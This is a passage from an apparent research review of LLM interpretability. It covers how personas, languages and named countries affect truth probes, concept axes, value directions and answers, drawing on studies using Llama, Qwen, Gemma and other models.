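Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing fixed probes with rebuilt axes, which measure different things. The fixed truth probes in the political study stayed largely accurate on ordinary statements, so the truth direction can't have turned far, even though the angles between other axes changed a lot. The fixed-structure view can therefore hold for plain facts and the reorganisation view for evaluative associations.

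Retraining a probe can also change its scores while barely changing how it ranks statements. Sturgeon and colleagues scored 14,400 statements with the original Llama and with fine-tuned personas, using both the original probe and probes retrained on each persona. Fine-tuning the model lowered the average score by 0.32, and changing the probe lowered it by 0.40. Yet for the Darwin persona, the two probes ranked the statements almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. This is another reason to trust comparisons between statements more than absolute scores.

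No study has refitted a truth probe under a prompted persona, so the model may still represent the facts along a slightly different direction that the original probe misses.

### Reading the activation before the answer

A model computes the first word of its reply from its activation at the last token of the prompt, so the information that determines that word must be present there by the final layers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte call this token "the position at which the model commits to a continuation". If a persona changes the activation there, the only reason may be that the model is about to give a different answer.

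This is a serious problem for the political truth probes, which Kozlowski and colleagues trained and applied at that position. A chatbot is usually about to agree with a true statement or object to a false one, so a probe trained there may learn to detect planned agreement. Its scores would then reverse when a persona disagrees. The model's behaviour without a persona fits this explanation, since it tended to endorse liberal claims and challenge conservative ones, and the probes' scores leaned the same way.

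The historical study took activations from the last token of the statement, inside the user's message. The model is less likely to prepare a verdict there, because the message has not ended. This could explain why Darwin's errors moved so little. Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the statements in the model's own turn, and the results did not change significantly, so who makes the statement seems to matter little. However, they did not test the token at which the model is about to judge the statement.

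The inversions during conversations are harder to explain as the model preparing its output. Lampinen and colleagues supplied both answers to every question, so the model was unlikely to choose half of the recorded answers. The inversions also appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as a probe could reliably detect factuality. The activation at a supplied "Yes" might still depend on whether the model had expected "Yes". Training the probe on opposite-day questions guards against the simplest form of this problem, but a long conversation could create expectations that the control doesn't cover.

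Kozlowski and colleagues directly checked how the choice of tokens affects the word axes by rebuilding them in Llama 3.1 8B from activations averaged over every token outside the system prompt. The resulting differences between the liberal and conservative personas correlated at 0.95 with those from the last token, but were about half as large on average (0.048, compared with 0.099).

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if only the last token carried the tilt, the average would contain a diluted copy with the same pattern. The size of the remaining difference is more informative. Tokens before the word contribute nothing to an axis, because their activations are the same whichever word follows. If the word and the tokens after it number ten, all contribute equally, and only the last has a tilted axis, the averaged tilt would be about a tenth of the last token's,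 not half. To produce half, the other nine would need an average tilt of about 0.042, over 40 per cent of the last token's.

The tilt is therefore probably not confined to the token that produces the answer. But some of the averaged tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, so the model could have started preparing its answer there. The check also covers only the axes, and no comparable check exists for the political truth probes, where planned agreement is a bigger concern.

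### The effects of context and layer

A smaller tilt in the average doesn't prove that the rest was output preparation, because averaging can also blur a word's meaning. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of extracting activations matters, without using personas. They showed eight models a noun with 16 others and asked for the two most closely related. Over many trials, they compared each of 5,000 nouns with all the others. They then tested whether nouns that led to similar choices also had similar activations.

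One study always took the activation at the noun itself but varied the text around it. Averaged over layers and models, the correlation with behaviour was 0.35 when the researchers averaged each noun's activations over 50 natural sentences. It rose to 0.46 when the noun appeared in the instructions for the choice task. The best-matching layer also moved from about 72 per cent of the way through the model to about 30 per cent.

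Instructions for a different task, free association, also gave 0.46, and asking what the word meant gave 0.43, so preparing for the particular choice can't explain the improvement. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over sentences mixes in other senses and topics. Averaging over tokens could similarly weaken a persona's effect.

The choice of layer also affects how reliable parts of the historical study are. On chat-formatted text, Sturgeon and colleagues' probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92 per cent of the time at layer 56 of Llama, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Several of their Llama results come from layer 30, including the comparison with other people's biographies and the finding that the probe's scores did not fall for modern truths Darwin would have rejected. Those two results are therefore weak evidence. The protection gap at layer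 56 is more reliable. The Qwen controls, which tied the effect to the right person's biography, are also more reliable because the probe ranked statements correctly 99 per cent of the time at the layer used.

### What truth probes measure

Critics questioned truth probes before anyone applied them to personas. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, summarise the objections of the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who found that two earlier kinds of probe failed on negated statements, even when the training data included negations. They also argued that truth is hard to separate from properties that usually accompany it, such as being widely believed. The concern that matters most for personas, raised by their work and a critique by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, is that a probe may detect what someone mentioned in the text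 would believe.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* partly explains the failure on negation. It trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly all the true sentences below the false ones. Probes from the middle layers ranked both affirmative and negated sentences correctly. The early layers may represent something like whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not".

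The paper also compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the stable one about 10 per cent. The two were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the stable direction dominated. Probing too early a layer can therefore cause the failure on negation. This reply is most convincing for simple facts, because probes transferred much less well to claims that take several steps to check, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

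It is harder to answer the objection that other properties accompany truth, because adding more ordinary facts doesn't help. "Paris is in France" is true, plausible and widely endorsed. Schouten and colleagues instead varied the context. In one example, a model is told that a picture shows four children playing in water, and then meets the claim that the children are wet. They measured the effect of the premise as

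$$\mathrm{PE} = p(h;q^{+}) - p(h)$$

where p(h) is the probe's probability for the claim alone and p(h; q⁺) is its probability after the premise. A good probe should respond, because nothing settles whether the children are wet until the model has information about the picture.

Their design also distinguishes two ways a model could use the premise. If the model relies on the speaker's label, calling the premise "incorrect" should cancel or reverse the premise's effect. If it relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, the label should make no difference. A persona could likewise change the model's estimate of what is true, or the model could just take the persona as given.

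Across Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the probes generally responded to context, but often also to premises that should not have mattered. The kinds of error varied with the layer, the model and the data. Schouten and colleagues also moved the premise's activation along the truth direction and measured where the claim then fell along it. The results suggest that the model uses this direction to draw inferences, but they don't establish that the direction represents truth independently of what the context supports.

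No single interpretation explains the persona experiments well. If the probes measured only truth, changing the role should not have changed the scores, but it did in all three studies. If they measured what the current speaker endorses, that would explain the reversals under political personas and in the scripted argument about consciousness, but Darwin's mistaken beliefs should also have scored as true, and they did not. Plausibility in context could explain why the scores for those beliefs fell less than the scores for other errors, but the Qwen controls are evidence against a general preference for old-fashioned claims.

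The results most likely differ because these probes detect different mixtures of truth, plausibility and endorsement, depending on their training examples and the token they use. A model may well represent several of these properties at once. Schouten and colleagues cite work by Wentao Zhu and colleagues in which linear probes recovered both what a character in a story believed and what was actually true. So even if one probe's output changes with the speaker, the model could still represent the facts separately.

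### How complex a change a prompt makes

Cheng and Kriegeskorte developed a way to distinguish displacements of a model's representations from changes in how those representations relate to each other. They gave a model the same items under two prompts, A and B, and looked for a single map that turned the activations under A into those under B. They fitted five kinds of map, each more flexible than the last.

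| Map | Formula | Effect on angles between rebuilt axes |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | x + b | None |
| Rotation or reflection, with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | None |
| Rotation or reflection, then separate scaling of each dimension | b + (x − a)QD | Can change them |
| Affine, which also mixes dimensions freely | b + (x − a)M | Can change them |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Can change them, and can bend straight lines |

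A little algebra connects these maps to the political study. An axis is a difference between activations, so the constants a and b cancel and an affine map turns an axis a_f into a_f M. The cosine between two axes becomes

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}_f\mathbf{M},\mathbf{a}_g\mathbf{M})=\frac{\mathbf{a}_f\,\mathbf{M}\mathbf{M}^{\top}\mathbf{a}_g^{\top}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_f\mathbf{M}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_g\mathbf{M}\rVert}$$

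For a rotation with uniform scaling, MMᵀ is c² times the identity matrix, so the cosine stays the same. Therefore, among these maps, only those that at least scale the dimensions separately can produce the tilts that Kozlowski and colleagues found.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the maps in three language models and three vision-language models. In one dataset of 1,920 short stories, prompt A asked for a story's topic and prompt B for its emotion. They fitted each map on four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, using the measure

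$$R_k^2 = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}_0-\mathrm{RSS}_k}{\mathrm{RSS}_0}$$

where RSS₀ is the total squared difference between the activations under the two prompts, and RSSₖ is what remains after applying map k. Displacement explained the largest share, especially in early layers. Moving to an affine map added the next largest, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Separate scaling and nonlinearity each added little.

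Displacement can account for most of the change in a model's representations even when the relations between concepts also change substantially. In the earlier example, a shear raises the cosine between tradition and goodness from 0 to 0.6 by moving each item 0.75 units toward "good" for every unit of tradition. If the items' tradition scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the persona also displaces every item by 3 units, the displacement contributes 9 to the average squared change and the shear contributes 0.75², or about 0.56. Displacement then accounts for 94 per cent of the total, although the two concepts have gone from unrelated to closely related. The shared-core and reorganisation views could both be right about such a model.

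To test the maps causally, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model under prompt A, replaced one layer's activation at the last token with its mapped version and let the model continue. They then measured whether the distances between items matched the categories that prompt B was about. The affine map was the simplest to come close to the geometry under prompt B. The nonlinear map did slightly better, and rotation with separate scaling did clearly worse. Displacement and rotation with uniform scaling could not do as well on this measure, because neither can change which items are closer together than others.

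Simple maps did better at changing the output. In one test, prompt A asked a vision-language model for the capital of France, and prompt B asked how many people were in a picture. Without intervention, the model answered "Paris". After the displacement, it kept answering "two" for different pictures, so it had switched to counting but wasn't giving the right counts. With rotation and uniform scaling, it answered "zero", "five" and "four" for three pictures, the same numbers that the activation from prompt B gave.

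The prompts in this study set tasks rather than personas, which limits how far its results apply to personas. Asking for emotion instead of topic changes which property the model has to report, while asking a conservative instead of a liberal about a trade union changes the verdict on the same question. The study also recorded and replaced activations at the last token, where stories should separate by emotion if the model is about to name one. Its affine result is therefore weak evidence that a persona changes concepts before the model prepares an answer. The shares also depend on the material, since maps fitted on the emotional stories transferred poorly to passages in different writing styles.

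The method carries over well, and the political study already provides suitable data. Its 9,493 words outnumber the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas 1,536 training stories are too few to determine an affine map of that size without extra assumptions. The fitted map would probably show a large displacement that marks the speaker as conservative, plus a smaller affine change that produces the tilts.

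### The remaining disagreement and how to test it

Separating plain facts from evaluative associations, and large displacements from changes in angle, resolves much of the conflict between studies. It is still unclear what happens to a settled fact when a persona rejects it, because the results for Darwin's errors and the chakras conversation conflict. It is also unclear how much either result depends on the model preparing an answer.

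A single experiment could address both questions. Researchers would give one model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, the personas of Darwin, a conservative and a believer in chakras. For each persona, half of the runs would start with a system prompt and the other half with a conversation in which the model had already defended the persona's views. The statements would include plain facts that the persona rejects, plain facts that it accepts and contested claims, matched for topic and for their scores without a persona. Researchers would record activations at the end of the statement, just before the reply and at a supplied answer, and test them with both a fixed truth probe and one refitted under the persona on facts that nobody disputes.

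The most important control would vary what the model has to do after reading the statement. In some runs it would judge whether the statement is true, and in others it would only translate it into French, which requires no such judgment. A further test would copy the statement's activations from a run with the persona into a run without one, then ask a related question. For a statement about the aether, the question might be whether light can cross a perfect vacuum. The copied activations would also carry Darwin's style, so the test should compare the result with that from copying a statement on which Darwin and modern science agree.

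| Measurement for a plain fact the persona rejects | If only the answer changes | If the representation of the fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe at the end of the statement | Still scores it as true | Scores it as less true or false |
| Fixed probe when the task is translation | Still scores it as true | The change remains |
| Refitted probe | Still scores it as true | Also scores it as less true or false |
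| Related question after copying | Ordinary answer | Answer shifts toward the persona's view |

If the fixed probe failed but the refitted probe still scored the fact as true, the model would still represent the fact as true, but along a different direction. The fixed probe would then be unreliable for monitoring the model, but its failure would not mean that the model had adopted the persona's belief. If the change appeared only after the model had defended the claim in conversation, that would suggest that prior commitment to the claim explains the difference between the Darwin and chakra cases.

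## Whether a model uses different concepts in different languages

Changing the language of a question can change a model's answer even without a persona. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 2 7B, which answers "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The explanation for such errors depends on what the model does between reading the Chinese question and writing the Chinese answer. Researchers have proposed three accounts of that process.

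On one account, a model maps all languages to a single concept space. "Water" and the French "eau" produce much the same activation in the middle layers, and language matters only in processing the input and producing the output. On a second account, the space is shared, but its shape comes from English, the main language of most training data. French distinguishes knowing a fact (*savoir*) from knowing a person (*connaître*), and an English-centred space would tend to blur the two. On a third, each language has partly separate representations, so a model could relate the same concepts differently in Hindi and in Spanish.

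The first two accounts are easy to confuse, because both predict that different languages produce similar activations in the middle layers.

### Reading activations as words

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To choose its next token, a model multiplies its final activation by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with the activation from an earlier layer:

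$$\mathrm{scores}_\ell = W_U\,h_\ell$$

The lens's reading of layer ℓ is the token with the highest score. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, gave Llama 3.1 70B the start of a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The model continued with the French words for water, lake and sun, but the lens's readings of earlier layers were the English words for all three.

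Such readings don't prove that the model reasons in English. The lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, so it shows even a language-neutral activation as a word in some language. Suppose an activation consists only of the concept of water, a direction **c** of length 1. Let the unembedding vector for "water" be **c** plus an English component, and the one for "eau" be 0.8**c** plus a French component of length 1, with both components perpendicular to **c** and to each other. "Water" scores 1 and "eau" scores 0.8, so the lens returns "water", although the activation contains nothing English. If a later layer adds 0.5 along the French component, "eau" rises to 1.3 and the lens returns "eau" instead. The model would seem to have translated from English, although the later layer only added the output language to a language-neutral concept.

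*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) gives a practical example of this worry. It applied a lens to the middle layers of a model that takes audio input while the model processed sound clips with English prompts. Of the top readings that were real words, 52.6 per cent were English and 38.5 per cent Chinese. On one music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The model probably wasn't translating English input into Chinese to process it.

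Barez and colleagues point out that the lens also assumes middle-layer activations already have the format that the output step requires. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the lens's readings are especially unreliable in early layers. Like a probe, the lens can't establish which information later layers use. According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and information the model relies on may never rank near the top.

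### Evidence for a space centred on English

To measure how common English readings are, Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of every word appeared in the lens's readings. The table gives the results for Mandarin.

| Model | Languages its developers trained it for | Mandarin words with an English reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
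| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Only Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere, officially supports Mandarin. English readings were most common for nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya-23, English readings were rare for words such as articles and prepositions, so these models were evidently not composing whole English sentences and translating them.

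Steering gives stronger evidence than the lens because it changes the output. Schut and colleagues built topic vectors for 72 target words from sentences in five languages. They added these vectors while a model continued a prompt, and counted a success when the text included the target word and remained coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that vectors from every language would work equally well if the concept space were universal.

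That expectation holds only if the vectors are equally accurate. Suppose that the vector for a concept in language l is

$$\mathbf{v}_l = \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{n}_l$$

where **u** is a shared direction of length 1 and **n** is estimation error perpendicular to it. The cosine between this vector and the shared direction is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lVert\mathbf{n}_l\rVert^2}}$$

If the error has length 0.5 in English and 1 in Dutch, the cosines are 0.89 and 0.71. Moving a Dutch sentence's representation a fixed distance along the English vector would then shift it further toward the concept than moving it the same distance along the Dutch vector, even though the space is not biased toward either language. A larger error in Dutch is plausible because these models process English more reliably.

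Vectors for the same concept in different languages had fairly high cosine similarities, and adding a vector for the language itself brought them closer together. Part of the difference between them was therefore systematic, so estimation error probably doesn't explain all of it. This is evidence against a fully shared space but fits the shared-core view.

The same study also found signs of sharing. The models processed facts about capital cities in similar layers whatever the language. Schut and colleagues then mixed the activations for one fact in two languages:

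$$\alpha\,\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{English}}$$

As α varied, the models generally kept giving the right capital and changed only the language of the answer, with a bias toward English. This result would be expected if each activation were roughly a fact component plus a language component.

### Evidence for shared concepts

Activation patching can test whether a model represents a concept separately from the language it is expressed in. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and observed which word the model then favoured.

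| Layer of the copied activation | Concept in the answer | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | lemon | Italian |
| After 16 | book | Italian |

In the middle row, the copied activation changed the output language but not the concept. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept.

This order is also compatible with a model that has a separate German "book" and French "book", each with its own route into Chinese. To rule that out, Dumas and colleagues averaged activations for one concept from prompts in several languages and inserted the average in place of the word to be translated from French into Chinese. The model was more likely to give the right Chinese word than when they used an activation from a single prompt. If the model couldn't represent the concept separately from each language, the average should have been a useless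 mixture. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, so the gain came from combining languages. The result held in five further models, including Aya-23 8B and Llama 2 70B.

The experiment is strong evidence against fully separate concepts, at least for simple words, but much weaker evidence against an English-centred space. If the model mapped every language's word for "book" onto an English-like concept, the average would also be English-like and would translate just as well. Dumas and colleagues also left out concepts that belong mainly to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. These are the concepts an English bias should distort the most.

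Models also share representations of grammar across languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B and Aya-23 8B, along with probes that detect properties such as tense and number in up to 23 languages. For each probe, they found the 32 autoencoder features that influenced it most. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages cut the accuracy of Llama's probes to 61 per cent, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64 per cent.

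The autoencoders learned their features mainly from English text, so they may have missed features specific to other languages and made the languages seem to share more than they do. However, some of the features also affected the model's translations. Changing a single one was often enough to turn a present-tense sentence into the past tense in several languages. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the model connects languages through shared concepts rather than English words, but they expect those concepts to be biased toward English.

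Their results conflict less with Schut and colleagues' than the two conclusions suggest. A model may encode a concept in a shared form and still rely on another representation when it writes. Translating a single word also allows few acceptable answers, whereas open-ended writing allows many continuations, so English could have more influence on which one the model produces.

### The effect of training languages and model size

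Changing a model's training languages makes a large difference to the lens readings, which suggests that English readings don't only reflect how the lens works. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared three models on translation. When translating from English into Chinese, Llama 3.1 8B had mostly English readings until the final layers. A version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese had mostly Chinese readings almost throughout. In Aya-23 8B, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27. English was the strongest, but they also included Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. When the input mixed two languages, the neurons most specific to that mixture were concentrated in the last five layers, which fits the idea that much of the language-specific processing happens close to the output.

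Size matters too, though it is less clear how. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages. At each layer, they used the lens to compare the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of their English translations:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{answers in the question's language})}{p(\text{answers in English})}$$

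The ratio was negative in the middle layers of the smaller models, which favours English, but positive from layer 22 onward in Gemma 2 27B. Plots of the activations were consistent with this. Different languages overlapped through much of the 9-billion-parameter model but formed tighter, separate clusters in the larger one.

Gemma 2 27B thus appears as the most English-centred model in one study and as an example of language-specific processing in the other. Both results can be right, because Schut and colleagues counted whether an English equivalent appeared at all, while Lim and colleagues measured which language had more probability. Lim and colleagues' prompts also listed the answer choices in the question's language. A larger model may be better at copying that text, which would raise the ratio without any change in the model's concepts.

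Processing languages separately seems to make a model's answers less consistent across them. Languages with higher ratios tended to get answers that agreed less with those in other languages. On a reading test, the correlation between ratio and consistency was −0.4 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and about zero for the 32-billion one, but on a commonsense test it was about −0.9 for both. Lim and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 2B's activations toward those for the same questions in English, which made its answers more accurate and more consistent with its English ones. Steering the other way made the answers worse. Larger models gained less from steering, perhaps because they can store and retrieve more knowledge in each language separately.

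Studies of newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have not settled whether their internal processing centres on English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that activations resembled those for English more closely in widely used languages than in less common ones, but it notes that this could reflect shared correct answers rather than reasoning centred on English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared Qwen 3 with models adapted to Japanese. In one that reasons in Japanese, Japanese tokens were prominent from the early layers even when the question was in English. In Qwen 3 itself, many of the tokens read from the layers were Chinese. A newer model's middle layers therefore needn't favour English, even if they favour some language.

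The most informative 2026 result comes from *Double Trouble* (2026), which doesn't rely on the lens. The paper compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one other language. It aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. The English concepts shifted more when a model learned a second language than they did between separate English-only training runs. For example, "wedding dress" could be closer to white in one model and closer to red in another, even though both received English input.

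A common space can therefore blend associations from all the languages in training, so it isn't necessarily neutral. The study doesn't show that a single trained model changes those associations when a user switches language. Testing this would require rebuilding the axes from prompts in each language, as Kozlowski and colleagues did for political personas.

### Value directions in different languages

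Values are a harder case than "book" or "lemon", because communities may disagree about what counts as fair or respectful even when they have matching words. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They translated English datasets for seven concepts, including fairness, deontology (duty-based ethics), truthfulness and harmfulness, into 15 other languages, and tested models from the Llama 2, Qwen and BLOOMZ families. For each language, they computed the difference between a model's mean internal representations of positive and negative texts, then tested whether this direction could distinguish the positive from the negative text in new pairs.

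The directions existed in every language the models were trained on. They identified the positive text in more than 65 per cent of pairs even in the worst case, a small model processing Chichewa, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With BLOOMZ 7B, accuracy exceeded 81 per cent in ten of its twelve languages.

In Llama 2 and Qwen, a direction from a language with plenty of training data often worked in a language with little, but the reverse was less common. In BLOOMZ, whose training data are more balanced, directions transferred both ways except for the rarest languages. Estimation error could produce this pattern, just as it could explain the success of English steering vectors. If the Swahili direction is noisy and the English one is clean, the English direction may classify Swahili texts better than the Swahili one, even though both estimate the same concept.

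Noise can't explain the angles between the languages' value directions in Llama 2. The English directions differed more from the other languages' directions than those did from one another. If noise were the cause, the English directions would have been the closest to the rest, because English had the least noise. The other texts were all machine translations, but that is unlikely to be why English stood apart, because it did not stand apart in BLOOMZ with the same texts. Llama 2 probably had an English-specific component in its value directions.

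Even so, Xu and colleagues could not have found out whether a model has different values in different languages. They gave the Japanese and Swahili texts the same labels as the English originals, so every direction separated what was labeled right in the English datasets from what was labeled wrong. If a Japanese community would have judged some cases differently, the labels did not reflect that. The researchers acknowledge this and leave cultural differences to later work.

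Later studies have added evidence that such directions affect behaviour. Steering with Han and colleagues' English value vectors raised questionnaire scores in five languages. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) built vectors for moral concerns such as care and loyalty and used them to shift questionnaire answers in 14 models, with more success in some than in others. But as with persona vectors, successful steering doesn't mean the directions are the same in every language.

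Comparing the relations among moral concepts across languages would be more informative. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.26 between the directions for six moral concerns in the small model OLMo-2 1B, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts such as tense and topic. If the angle between the directions for loyalty and fairness differed reliably between Arabic and Spanish prompts, that would be evidence that the model organises moral concepts differently in the two languages.

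Comparing concepts across languages requires a baseline for differences due to chance. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) provides one for word embeddings by repeating the comparison on shuffled data. Dimensions of emotion were broadly aligned across languages in that study, with clearer differences for arousal (how calming or exciting a word is). Applying the same check to value directions inside a language model would separate real differences from noise in the estimates.

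### Moral judgments in six languages

Models give different moral verdicts in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A revised version covers 13 open-weight models, including the recent Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Three of the four datasets are translations, and the fourth, UniMoral, contains judgments that people made in each of the six languages. The table shows how well the models' choices matched those judgments, measured by F1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

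| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

If switching to Hindi led a model to adopt Hindi speakers' values, its Hindi answers should have matched their judgments about as well as its English answers matched those of English speakers. The Hindi answers matched less well, which suggests that models don't simply adopt local values when they switch languages. But it isn't clear from the scores alone whether the models' values lean toward English or the models understand Hindi less well. Some of the gap may also come from how much the people judging in each language disagreed with one another.

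The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B classify the ethical reasoning in answers from Qwen 3.5 27B. Qwen most often weighed consequences in five languages and most often appealed to duty in Hindi. But written explanations are also output, and may not reflect what determined the verdict.

Different verdicts don't establish different value directions. Suppose a model calls an action permissible when

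$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b > 0$$

where **v** is its direction for moral acceptability, **h** is its representation of the dilemma and b is a general leaning toward one answer. Let the English version of a dilemma score 0.4 with b = 0, so the model permits the action. If the model misses a mitigating detail in Hindi, the product may fall to −0.1. If it represents the dilemma perfectly but tends to say no in Hindi, with b = −0.6, the total is −0.2. The model forbids the action in both cases, although **v** is the same in all three. Identical verdicts are equally inconclusive, because two different directions can put a dilemma on the same side of the boundary.

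### Three causes of a changed answer

A model's answer to the same question can change between languages because the model uses a different concept, draws on different knowledge, or fails to put the right answer into the output language. Each cause should produce a different pattern in the model's internal representations.

| Cause | Example | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different concept | "Wedding dress" is closer to red in one language and to white in another | Axes rebuilt in each language meet at different angles |
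| Different knowledge retrieved | The model retrieves a fact in English but not in Yoruba | The axes agree, but the right answer never becomes prominent in the middle layers |
| Late failure of translation | "Ottawa" in the middle layers becomes "Toronto" in Chinese | The right answer is prominent in the middle layers and loses in the last ones |

The evidence for failures in the late layers is the most direct. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 560M on 2,619 facts, using 12 languages for Llama and 7 for BLOOM. When Llama answered correctly, the right answer rose in the lens's rankings from about layer 12, both in English and in the question's language. From layer 28, the English answer fell while the answer in the question's language kept rising. When a model answered wrongly, the right answer often rose in the same way, but a wrong answer overtook it in the final layers.

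The team then tried to bypass those layers. For each language, they fitted a linear map from a late layer to the final one, using facts that the model had recalled correctly. Replacing the last layers with this map raised Llama's average accuracy from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent and BLOOM's from 43.2 to 51.7. A linear map could not have supplied the missing facts, so the models must have encoded some answers that they didn't output. But the map removed only about a sixth of Llama's errors. The rest may have come from missing knowledge, or from failures in the last layers that a linear map can't repair.

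Evidence that language affects which knowledge a model retrieves is less direct. Lim and colleagues found that knowledge available in other languages remained hard to retrieve in Yoruba, even in larger models. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2 32B for phrases matching its moral explanations, and most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer. But a search for Chinese phrases will almost inevitably find Chinese pages, so this result is weak evidence of which knowledge the model used. Retrieval may also depend on what a language implies about the user's culture.

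A moral dilemma has no agreed answer to look for in the middle layers, but researchers can use the model's own English verdict as a reference. If the Hindi verdict differs, they could copy the middle-layer activations for the dilemma from the English run into the Hindi run. If the Hindi verdict then matched the English one, the difference would have arisen while the model was interpreting the dilemma, through either its concepts or its knowledge. If the verdict didn't change, a general leaning in Hindi or a failure in the later layers would be more likely, although the model might also have drawn on parts of the Hindi prompt that the researchers had not replaced.

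## What naming a country does inside the model

Japanese speakers who are asked in English what colour a pumpkin is often say green, because most pumpkins in Japan are green. GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese, but "green" when the question mentions Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, use this example to distinguish two cues to a user's culture: the language of the prompt, and an explicit statement such as "I live in Turkey". The model's weights are the same for both answers, so it must already have had the information about Japanese pumpkins when it answered "orange".

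### Two cues of unequal strength

Veselovsky and colleagues compared the cues using questions with two options, one American and one from a country where the tested language is spoken. For example, the most common alcoholic drink "around here" could be rakı or whiskey. Other questions asked for the user's likely name or city. Seven models answered in English with the country named, and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without it. Naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. The difference was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B.

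Some of this gap has nothing to do with culture. The two conditions also differ in language, so a model that reads Bengali badly will have a wide gap whatever it has learned about Bangladesh. GPT-4o also often refused to guess, declining 64 per cent of the questions about cities when the prompt gave no country. But poor comprehension can't be the main cause, because putting a single local word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question greatly narrowed the gap.

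Naming the country also affects answers about values more than changing the language does. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences between their six scores. Translating the questionnaire from English into Chinese reduced the models' distance from China by 15.2 per cent, while naming China in the system prompt and keeping the questionnaire in English reduced it by 29.8 per cent.

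The effects of the two cues did not add together. With the questionnaire in Chinese and China named, the total distance was only about 21.5 per cent lower than with the questionnaire in English and no country named. GPT-4.1 came close to China's scores when the questions were in Chinese, but both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States' scores under every prompt, even though DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

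### Where the two cues take effect

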